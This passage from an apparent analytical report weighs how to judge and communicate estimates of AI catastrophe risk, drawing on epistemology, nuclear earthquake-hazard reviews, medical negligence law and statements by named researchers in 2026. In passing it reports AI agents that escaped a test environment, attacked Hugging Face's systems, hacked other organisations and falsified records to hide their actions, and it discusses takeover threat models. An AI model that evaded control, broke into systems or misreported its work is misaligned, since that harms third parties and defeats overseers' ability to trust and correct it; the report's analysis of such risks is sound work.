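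Most of the other cruxes stay open until 2030. The strongest of these is whether an evaluator will conclude by then that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant, since the agents escaped their test environment and some falsified their records, but it does not meet that standard. If no evaluator has reached that conclusion by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant's answers imply a risk of about 23%, down from 25%.

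## Deciding which positions are reasonable

The two groups in the 2023 study could each summarise the other's case, but they still ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%. Anyone advising a government or writing a report on such a dispute must decide whether both estimates can be reasonable and which other positions to include.

### Can one body of evidence support two opinions?

Under the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any claim. If the evidence on AI supports a probability of 5%, everyone who has that evidence and gives another figure has made a mistake. Permissivists think evidence sometimes allows more than one rational opinion. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, cites the philosopher Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, although all of them may be careful and rational.

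Roger White gave the best-known argument for uniqueness in 2005. Suppose the evidence in a trial allows a juror to rationally believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could study the evidence for a week, or she could take one of two pills at random. One pill would convince her that he is guilty and the other that he is innocent. Her belief would be rational either way, so White concludes that studying would give her no better chance of reaching the truth. He finds this absurd, so he rejects the assumption that the evidence allows both beliefs.

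Schoenfield replies that people can weigh evidence by different standards, and more than one may be rational. The juror trusts her own standards to lead her to the truth, so she has a good reason to apply them and refuse the pill. White's side can ask why she trusts those standards over others that are equally rational. Schoenfield answers that nobody can justify their most basic standards without relying on them, not even someone who believes in uniqueness. Simpson (2017) thinks this reply fails but that a different appeal to standards can succeed, as he explains in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*.

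In *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec answer White with an imaginary room of ten people who have the same evidence but reason about it differently. For every hypothesis, nine of them reach the correct conclusion and one reaches the opposite conclusion, but nobody can predict who that will be. Each person is therefore right 90% of the time, far better than the 50% she would get from a pill that gave her a belief at random. They compare the room to climate research groups that make different predictions from roughly the same data.

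The example gives less support to someone who knows how the others answered. If she knows only that one person in the room is wrong, she can be 90% confident in her own answer. If she learns that a colleague disagrees with her, one of the two must be the person who is wrong, so her confidence should fall to 50%. If all nine disagree with her, she is certainly wrong. The 90% also comes from a long record of correct answers, which nobody has for AI catastrophes.

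Permissivists have a stronger argument against demanding a single exact number. Schoenfield asks how many black ravens someone must see before she may believe that all ravens are black. It is hard to imagine why the answer would be 28 rather than 27, and just as hard to see why 5% would be the only rational estimate of AI risk and 6% a mistake.

According to *New argument for uniqueness about evidential support*, defenders of uniqueness can instead explain apparently reasonable disagreement by saying that the two people have different evidence, that one of them has reasoned badly, or that the only rational attitude is an imprecise one that includes both opinions. Schoenfield doubts the first explanation for palaeontologists, who can all read the same books and papers. It is more plausible for AI, where some evaluators have seen documents that the companies redacted. On the third explanation,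 the right answer would be a range such as 1% to 20%, and anyone who insisted on 5% would be claiming too much precision.

### What this means for one estimate among many

If the five experts whose estimates ran from 0.1% to 50% have the same evidence and uniqueness is true, at most one of their estimates is fully rational, so each expert should suspect that she has made a mistake. If permissivism is true, some of them may differ only in their standards.

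Schoenfield thinks that when a question allows several rational answers, an expert may keep her estimate. She should become less confident if she has reason to suspect that her opinion is irrational, for example because someone may have drugged her. But she does not have to set aside her own reasoning about the question and still show that her estimate is likely to be true. Even a perfectly rational person who had worked everything out alone could not do that.

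She is less sure about opinions people adopt as adults under the influence of a particular school, because these may conflict with standards they already had. Many people form their views on AI catastrophe this way, through a fellowship or an employer, so they have more reason to check those views than her general argument suggests.

Permissivism also affects when to defer to experts. Schoenfield describes an atheist who admits that a priest knows more about the Bible but does not take the priest's word on miracles, because the two weigh evidence differently. A sceptic could similarly accept what METR's staff report from Anthropic's private documents without adopting the staff's view of the danger.

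Some opinions are still unreasonable. Titelbaum and Kopec quote the philosopher Patrick Suppes on a man who has bought grapes at a shop 15 times and never got rotten ones. Suppes would call it unreasonable for the man to put the probability of getting rotten grapes at two-thirds, although Suppes could not say which probability would be best. An evaluator of AI risk can likewise reject some positions without knowing which of the others is right.

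The range of reasonable estimates should narrow as evidence improves. Suppose starting estimates of 1% and 10% are both reasonable. Evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is real raises them to 2.9% and 25%. Evidence that is 1,000 times as likely raises them to 91% and 99%. Today's evidence about AI catastrophe is much closer to the weaker kind, so even a strict evaluator will have to accept a wide range of estimates.

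### How earthquake studies separate advocates from evaluators

American nuclear regulators have had to set a range of reasonable positions since the 1980s, when two major studies of earthquake hazard in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. Both studies relied on expert judgement because data were limited. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two partners then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how such studies should use experts. NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describes the current process. American nuclear plants used this process to reassess their earthquake hazards after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

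The process separates two roles that people often combine in debates about AI. A proponent defends a particular model, such as a theory of how earthquake shaking weakens with distance. An evaluator must examine all the relevant data and models impartially, then represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs from the lowest defensible value to the highest.

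In one of the more demanding versions, the evaluators first hold a workshop to help them collect data and models. At a second workshop, proponents of rival models debate one another and answer the evaluators' challenges. The evaluators then build a combined model, weight each alternative, and defend their choices at a third workshop. A separate panel of reviewers follows the whole project and must confirm in writing at the end that the evaluators considered the relevant views and gave adequate reasons for what they included and left out.

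No test can prove that the evaluators have captured the centre, body and range. The NRC acknowledges this and adds that the study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. Confidence in the result comes from the process and the reviewers' endorsement.

Evaluators must leave out any model they consider indefensible. The NRC rules out giving it a small weight to seem inclusive, partly because this can have unforeseen effects on the result. Suppose an evaluator's defensible models of AI risk average 2%. If she gives a 5% weight to an estimate of 99% that she considers indefensible, her average rises to almost 7%. Leaving out a defensible view would also distort the result, and the NRC warns that evaluators often make the range too narrow because people underestimate their own uncertainty.

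The guidelines also protect experts from anchoring on a convenient answer, such as the amount of shaking a plant's design can already withstand. They advise organisers to show early results only relative to a reference case, so the experts can see which assumptions matter without seeing the absolute hazard. The organiser of an AI panel could do the same by asking experts to debate the steps of an argument like Carlsmith's before anyone multiplies the probabilities together.

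AI risk resembles earthquake hazard in that direct data are scarce, informed people interpret them differently, and someone has to decide anyway. But seismologists can compare parts of their models with recorded earthquakes, and they largely agree on what a good model looks like. People evaluating positions on AI risk would have to decide which are defensible while experts still disagree about whether theoretical arguments, forecasting records or laboratory tests deserve the most weight. Impartial evaluators would also be hard to find, since many people with the right knowledge work with AI companies or have publicly taken a side.

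An earthquake study also has no effect on the chance of an earthquake, whereas a report on AI could change the risk by persuading companies or governments to act. And AI changes much faster than a fault line. The NRC's procedure for updating old studies may help here. A small team checks whether new information would change the result before the sponsors decide whether to keep the study, revise part of it or replace it.

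### Bolam, Bolitho and the limits of professional opinion

When a patient sues a doctor and experts disagree about the treatment, English courts have to decide whether a medical opinion is acceptable. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the patient had fractured both hips during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor held him down, and doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

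A responsible body of doctors can be very small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted that 11 spinal surgeons could be a responsible body, although the country had more than 1,000 orthopaedic surgeons.

The Bolam rule came close to letting the profession judge itself, and the House of Lords limited it in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties had suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him. She said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether that decision would have been acceptable. The Lords held that an expert opinion must withstand logical analysis, however distinguished the doctors who hold it. In particular, the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. The boy's family still lost, and the judges expected to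 reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely.

Evaluators of AI risk can learn from these cases that a small group may hold a reasonable view, and that even the most eminent group must give reasons for its view. But the Bolam rule determines whether a doctor is to blame, not which treatment is best. An AI company that adopted the rule could defend almost any release by finding a few respected experts who approved. Courts can also identify a body of doctors by their qualifications and practice, but it is much harder to identify a comparable body of AI risk experts because the field has no licences.

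The Bolam rule is least suitable for deciding how much risk other people should bear. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable patient would consider significant, even if doctors don't normally disclose it. By the same reasoning, AI experts can judge whether 1% is a defensible estimate of the risk of disaster, but they have no special authority to decide that the public should accept that risk.

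### Four tests for a position

The earthquake guidelines and the court cases suggest four questions to ask about any position on AI catastrophe.

1. **What exactly does it claim?** Nobody can evaluate the statement that AI is dangerous without knowing the outcome, the period and the conditions.
2. **Does it answer the strongest objection?** Proponents in an earthquake study have to do this in front of their rivals, and Bolitho requires something similar of medical experts.
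3. **Does it fit known results?** These include incidents, test results and the record of earlier predictions.
4. **What would change it?** If a theory makes every possible observation equally likely, no observation can count against it, but none can support it either.

A position may deserve closer examination because of how many people hold it, how extreme its estimate is or who would profit from it, but those facts cannot replace these questions. A position that passes is reasonable but not necessarily true. Two opposing positions may both pass, and even an evaluator who believes in uniqueness should then keep both until someone finds the mistake.

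### The main positions on AI catastrophe

Much of the public argument about AI catastrophe is among four positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the most alarming one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, considers the risk substantial. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a powerful but ordinary technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In a 2023 reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from present harms.

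| Position | Central claim | Strongest objection | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain disaster (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone | Developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems | A reliable way to read and set the goals of very capable AI |
| Substantial risk (Christiano) | People may permanently lose control of AI | Current systems do not seem to seek lasting control | Far more capable systems that stay under control for years, even when they could escape it |
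| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI will change society over decades, and people can stay in control | AI companies can adopt AI at once, and a system can do harm before society adopts it | Fast adoption in high-stakes work, or grave harm despite ordinary safeguards |
| Distraction (Gebru, Bender and colleagues) | Attention to hypothetical disasters comes at the expense of people AI already harms | Governments can deal with both | Evidence that concern about extinction takes nothing away from work on present harms |

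Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence in this way, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This claim is clear but conditional. Someone who accepts it but sees only a 30% chance that anyone will build such a system by 2050 should put the risk from this route by then at no more than 30%. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection in the table by arguing that lessons from an AI too weak to kill everyone may not apply to the first one that can, and that humanity would not get a second try. This serious reply shows that the lessons might fail, but not that they almost certainly will. A reader who puts the risk at 95% must believe that all the ways humanity might survive add up to only a 5% chance.

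Their view is also hard to test in advance. Yudkowsky has long argued that the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it, just as a spectator can predict that a grandmaster will beat an amateur without predicting the moves. If so, little that happens before the disaster could show he is wrong. The attack on Hugging Face fits his view that developers do not fully control what their training produces, but it fits several less extreme views equally well. The book makes a defensible case that AI poses a grave danger, but it states its conclusion with more confidence than its arguments support.

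Christiano's most recent statement is less precise than his 2023 estimates. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now thinks there is a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and permanent results. A reader could take "meaningful" to mean 2% or 40%. In 2023, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He also admitted that his numbers change from day to day.

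His 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* replies to the objection that current systems do not seek control. People might gradually hand decisions to systems that do well on whatever is easy to measure, and later find that they cannot take those decisions back, even if no system wanted power at the start. This argument is compatible with both the Hugging Face attack and the reassuring evidence about the agents' motives. That is also its weakness, because an estimate of 22% fits almost any set of early events. Middling estimates can seem reasonable just because they lie between two extremes, but they need reasons as much as the extremes do.

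Narayanan and Kapoor write that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact", and they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and that people would trust an AI with critical decisions only after it had proved reliable in minor work. The record supports much of this. AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected, but its effects on GDP and employment have been small.

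Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong on how quickly AI will change the wider economy, but weaker on events inside AI companies, including how quickly they can improve AI. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, before anyone had trusted them with important work. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security should have stopped the attack, as several security researchers said. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is also hard for them to explain, though the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

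Gebru, Bender and their colleagues wrote that AI's harms are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". Someone could accept this and still give extinction a probability of 10%, so it is a mistake to assume that everyone who holds this position is certain AI will never cause a catastrophe. In experiments published in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether discussion of existential risk distracts people from present harms. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public concern, but weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money to divide between the two.

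People who hold this position also point to the companies' motives. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon, mentions cynics who can see why AI companies might exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. That motive is a reason to check the companies' claims, but it does not answer the arguments of people who have no shares to sell.

Each position has a defensible central claim, and some of these claims are compatible. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy, with Christiano about research inside AI companies, and with Gebru and Bender about which victims need help today. Sorting people into four camps makes the debate easier to follow but hides such combinations, which Field's overlapping clusters suggest are common.

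### Fringe views and false consensus

An evaluator can misrepresent the field by presenting a fringe view as equal to the others. If a broadcaster invites one guest who is certain of disaster and another who sees no danger, viewers get the impression of two equal sides. Each guest would have been in the minority among the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey.

Rarity alone is no reason for the broadcaster to ignore them, because a rare view can have good arguments behind it, like that of the 11 spinal surgeons. A fair report would state separately how many experts hold a view and how well it survives criticism. Some views do not survive criticism, however many experts hold them. Anyone still claiming in late 2026 that AI cannot discover unknown software flaws, for example, would have to account for the two that Astra found during a single test.

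The opposite error is to announce a consensus that does not exist, often because people agree on a weak claim and a headline writer reports a stronger one. Most respondents in Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that does not mean they thought catastrophe was likely. Karanam made a similar mistake in the other direction when she concluded that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat.

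Vague terms can also create an apparent consensus. Weldon's column begins with extinction but soon turns to overvalued shares and the roughly $800 billion that the largest data-centre companies look set to invest in 2026. An economist who fears a crash and a researcher who fears losing control of AI would both say they worry about AI risk, even if neither shares the other's concern.

An organiser can even produce a consensus by choosing the panel. If she counts only people who have published on AI safety as qualified, the panel will probably agree widely that the danger is serious, and if she invites only people who build commercial products, it may agree that the danger is not serious. The earthquake guidelines partly address this by requiring evaluators to record which models they left out and why. In 2022, for example, an evaluator might have excluded the possibility that AI would reach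 gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters thought very unlikely. Once AI had reached that level, a later evaluator could have used the written reason to see which assumption had failed and check what else depended on it.

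## Reporting the judgement, acting on it and revising it

After an evaluator has decided which positions on AI catastrophe are defensible, she has to report her conclusions. Her report may go to a minister who must make a decision that month, and later to a colleague who has to redo the work with new evidence. Before writing it, she has to decide whether to give a probability.

### The case against giving a number

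Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept forecasts of human extinction from AI as an academic exercise and a help to private decision-makers, but object to governments using them. A government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to those who disagree, and they think no forecaster can provide that justification.

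Human extinction from AI has no reference class, or set of similar past cases that a forecaster could count to justify a probability. People have suggested the extinction of other species and the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. The main unknowns with AI are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and no comparable theory covers those.

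Experts' personal judgements of AI risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can tell from past scores which of these people to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The first is better, but the two differ on only a hundredth of all events, and only slightly on those. Showing the difference would therefore take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score.

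An analyst can check the low forecasts separately, which weakens this argument. If the second forecaster gives each of 2,000 events a 1% chance, about 20 should happen, but on average only ten will. If her figures were right, a total that low would occur only about 1% of the time, so an analyst can detect exaggerated fears of ordinary rare events. Nobody can check whether someone who judges rare epidemics and market crashes well is also good at judging AI extinction, so the argument about scoring ultimately depends on the missing reference class.

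Other critics prefer to discuss how a disaster might happen. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, named after the shorthand for a person's probability of AI catastrophe, recommends examining the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind them. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible means of extinction, and found that each would require human action and that anyone who attempted it would face significant obstacles.

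### Leaving out the number keeps the guess

The usual reply is that a report without numbers contains the same guess but makes it harder to examine. Vermeer's team concluded that the threats of extinction "cannot be ruled out", which is as vague as OpenAI's similar phrase about Astra. Anthropic's August rating of "low" is also vague. The company added that it was "less confident" than before, but readers can't learn much from this if they don't know what "low" meant.

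Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, used both forms in September 2026. In a post quoted by CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He then wrote that current models pose "low" risk and that he was worried about superintelligence, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports. The statements are consistent because they concern different systems, but someone who read only the second would not have known how worried he was.

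Decisions also imply probabilities. A government that refuses a precaution because it considers the danger too unlikely is acting as if the probability were below some threshold. Its critics can argue about that threshold only if someone states it.

People can misinterpret numerical estimates too, but numbers can expose disagreements that words would hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, and they take the episode as evidence that people cannot interpret such figures. But if Khan had called the risk "modest" instead of giving a figure, nobody would have noticed that she meant something unusual by it.

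Small reporting errors can also change a number's meaning. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says Anthropic researchers see a more than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity "this decade". The article itself correctly says "within the next decade", which extends the forecast to 2036.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability has no authority by itself, and that a survey average is a poor reason for a costly law. Their demand that forecasters explain their process and evidence is also sound, and is a reason to publish the number together with its basis. Narayanan also told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about".

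### Point estimates, ranges and words

| Format | Example | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 5% | A calculation produced this figure |
| Range | 1% to 10% | The truth is probably near whichever end the reader prefers |
| Word | "Low" | Whatever the reader already means by "low" |
| Ratings of evidence and agreement | Limited evidence, low agreement | Experts think the risk is small |

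A range is more honest than a single figure if the report explains what the range covers. It could show the spread of opinion in a panel, or the results one person gets from different defensible assumptions. Small changes to Carlsmith's premises, for example, gave estimates from 1.8% to 12%. In a discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader complained that people remember only the lowest number in a range. He cited the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. He believed, based on private correspondence that others cannot check, that more than 80% of specialists would have put it above 10%. Giving a central estimate along with the range can keep readers from remembering only the lowest number.

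The best-known standard definitions of probability words are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. These definitions help only readers who use them, and when the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from IPCC reports in 2009, many people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%. Their interpretations were closer to the IPCC's when the range appeared beside the word.

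The scale is also too coarse for reporting the risk of AI catastrophe. Both 0.38% and one in a million would count as "exceptionally unlikely", although the first could justify expensive precautions and the second might not.

### Rating the evidence and the agreement separately

The IPCC's other practice, rating evidence and agreement separately, is more useful here. The IPCC rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high. Together, the two ratings determine the level of confidence in the finding, from very low to very high. The IPCC generally attaches a probability only to findings in which it has high confidence.

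The evidence on whether people will permanently lose control of AI systems within ten years is limited, since it consists of theoretical arguments, tests that models may recognise as tests, and incidents that fell far short of that outcome. Agreement is low, because able people who know this evidence give probabilities that differ by a factor of 100 or more. Confidence is therefore very low, and an author who followed the IPCC's practice would describe the evidence and the dispute without giving a likelihood.

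A narrower claim draws much more agreement. CBS News reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI systems hacked other organisations' computers. Few people dispute that this happened, so a report could state it with high confidence and separately address the argument about what it means.

The ratings of evidence and agreement have to stay separate because a single confidence score would hide cases where agreement is high but evidence is limited. This can happen when everyone on a panel learned the same argument from the same few people.

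Very low confidence in a claim does not make the claim improbable, and confusing the two could be harmful in the case of AI. An evaluator should therefore make one departure from the IPCC's practice and give her own probability after the two ratings, labelled as a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser on why reporting both matters. Two risks of 5% may require different policies if one estimate rests on thousands of similar cases and the other on intuition. The second estimate could fall to 1% or rise to 30% after one good investigation, so a government has more reason to pay for that investigation before it does anything irreversible.

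### When people who disagree about the risk can agree on a measure

*The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, doubts Hubinger's figure but argues that "rejecting the prediction does not require rejecting the precaution". A short calculation shows when that is true.

If a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss of *L*, a measure that halves its probability prevents an expected loss of ½*pL*. The measure is worth taking if that exceeds its cost *C*, so the break-even probability is 2*C*/*L*. If the loss is 100, a measure that costs 0.1 is justified when the risk is above 0.2%, and one that costs 1 when it is above 2%.

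The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Halving the risk would lower it by 0.19 percentage points on the first estimate and by 1.5 on the second.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.38%? | Worth it at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 2% | No | Yes |
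| 2 | 4% | No | No |

These two people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of eight, but they need to argue only about the middle row. An adviser could waste a long time reconciling their estimates when the government is considering only the first measure.

They must also agree about how well the measure works. If the superforecaster thinks the cheap measure would remove only a fifth of the risk, its value to her falls to 0.076 and she should reject it. Many disputes about AI policy may focus on doom when the real disagreement is over whether a licence or an audit would prevent anything.

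Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a stricter rule, that policies should suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In the calculation, that amounts to setting *p* at zero, so other benefits must justify every measure. Reporting AI incidents might pass, since it also helps with everyday failures. But even someone who is sure that the risk is 3% would have to reject the measure that costs 1.

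A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty also means the risk could turn out to be high, and that policies should help in that case too. The same reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a prediction about something that has never happened. Their defence is that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban, but a much weaker reason to oppose a reporting rule that is easy to comply with.

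### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 100 for the loss depends on disputed values. Someone who counts only people alive today will assign extinction a far smaller loss than someone who also counts everyone who might have lived later. Others reject the comparison because they think no company may expose the public to a serious risk of death without the public's consent, whatever the benefits. The calculation also leaves out how burdens and benefits are distributed. For example, most of the burden of restricting the open release of AI models would fall on people who use those models, while any extra safety would benefit everyone.

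Side effects can change whether a measure is justified. Suppose the measure that costs 1 halves a 3% risk but slows down only the careful developers, so that a careless one takes the lead and adds one percentage point of risk. The total risk then falls only to 2.5%. That reduction is worth 0.5, which is less than the measure costs, so the measure is no longer justified.

A different problem is that a very large loss can justify costly measures even when its probability is very small. If someone sets the loss at ten billion instead of 100, halving a risk of one in a billion is worth 5, more than any measure in the table costs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. By such reasoning, almost any story about the end of the world could justify almost any sacrifice. Philosophers have no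 agreed solution. In practice, an evaluator can report whether her recommendation would still hold if the loss were much smaller, and distrust it if it would not.

The probability in the formula must also be the risk without the precaution being evaluated. Another reader of the essay gave the example of an asteroid. If astronomers were certain that people would deflect it, they would put the chance of an impact close to zero, but people would still need to deflect it. Forecasters often take the precautions they expect into account when they estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, so using their estimates in the formula undervalues those precautions.

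### Writing a report that someone else can revise

Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, because AI research might suddenly start to accelerate itself. A report on this risk therefore needs a date after which readers should check it before relying on it, and enough detail for whoever checks it to find out what has changed.

A report of a risk estimate should begin with the assumptions behind it. If an estimate of 10% depends on humans continuing to do some of the AI research until 2030, the report should state this and give the estimate that would apply if the assumption failed. A later reader could then correct the figure without repeating the work.

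A member who dissents should write her own paragraph, rather than have the report say only that some members disagreed. She should give her estimate, her reasons, and something she expects to see that the majority does not. She should also say whether she disputes the facts, the meaning of the question or the amount of risk that people should accept, since new evidence can settle only disputes about the facts.

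The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which said the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau turned out to be right. But the version the government published that month left the dissent out, so the public saw a more united judgement than officials did. An AI developer could make the same mistake by leaving dissent out of a shortened risk report that it publishes.

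Finally, the report should list observations that would raise or lower the estimate, and by how much. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, investigators will find that AI agents have kept a large operation hidden inside a company for months, and she would raise her estimate to 25% if they did. To be consistent, she must lower it to 6.25% if they find nothing of the kind by then. People who worry about AI often list the warning signs that would alarm them further but not what they would conclude if the signs failed to appear, while sceptics tend to leave out what they would conclude if the signs did appear.

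### Who changed their minds in September 2026, and why

In September 2026, several people who work on AI announced that they considered the danger urgent. Cotra attributes the shift among researchers and industry leaders to the summer's incidents and an apparent acceleration in AI progress. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* questioned where their numbers had come from. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought the warnings exaggerated what AI would do soon, but still found them plausible enough to be disturbing.

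Christiano explained his views most fully. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors, had given him a seat on its board and on the committee that oversees safety across the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) called the risk "meaningful" and put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them. They imply a risk of about 11.5% over the second and third years if the first passes safely, so he expects the yearly risk to grow.

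The 22% chance of an AI takeover that Paul Christiano gave in 2023 had no three-year limit, so this estimate should not be read as a fall from it. In Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, also from 2023, he gave powerful AI only a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), reports that he told Patel there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

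Christiano's view of how dangerous such AI would be has changed much less. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people made no policy effort to prevent one. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, calls the risk "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. His view of the timing has changed most, and a headline that reported only his latest percentage would leave this out.

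He cited two kinds of evidence. The first was that AI may soon automate AI research. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, while he thought it could take from several months to several years. The second was that companies train AI agents to maximize reward, and that recent incidents suggest this can lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done.

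Christiano had named the second kind of evidence in advance, at least roughly. In 2023 he said he was unsure about an AI takeover partly because he did not know whether AI systems would learn to deceive their developers. He does not seem to have said which observations would answer that question or how much they would change his mind. Zvi remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016. This could mean that Christiano's theory has held up well, or that he would have seen any outcome as confirming it. If he had written down in 2023 what he expected to observe, with numbers, it would be easier to decide between these explanations.

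The other public statements are harder to assess as changes of mind.

| Person | Statement in September 2026 | Evidence cited | Was it named in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 4% risk within a year, 15% within three | Automation of AI research, and incidents of agents evading control | Partly, but without amounts |
| Hubinger | More than 10% risk of extinction within a decade | AI improving itself faster than Anthropic had expected | His posts mention no earlier test |
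| Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Rapid progress, the race between companies, and colleagues' private fears | His posts mention no earlier test |

Hubinger's evidence is somewhat persuasive because it implies that an earlier expectation inside Anthropic was wrong. But Coxon gave no previous estimate, so readers could not tell whether he had changed his mind or was making a long-held view public. Giving up his job over that view shows that he was sincere, but not what he thought a year earlier. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, he thought "warning shots" such as the attack on Hugging Face made an agreement between American companies more realistic, although he still doubted that anyone would prevent a global race.

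The clearest case of advance notice that month came from OpenAI. When it classified Astra as Critical on September 1, it applied a definition it had already written down, so outsiders could compare the evidence with that definition. None of the three individuals had given outsiders anything as definite to check.

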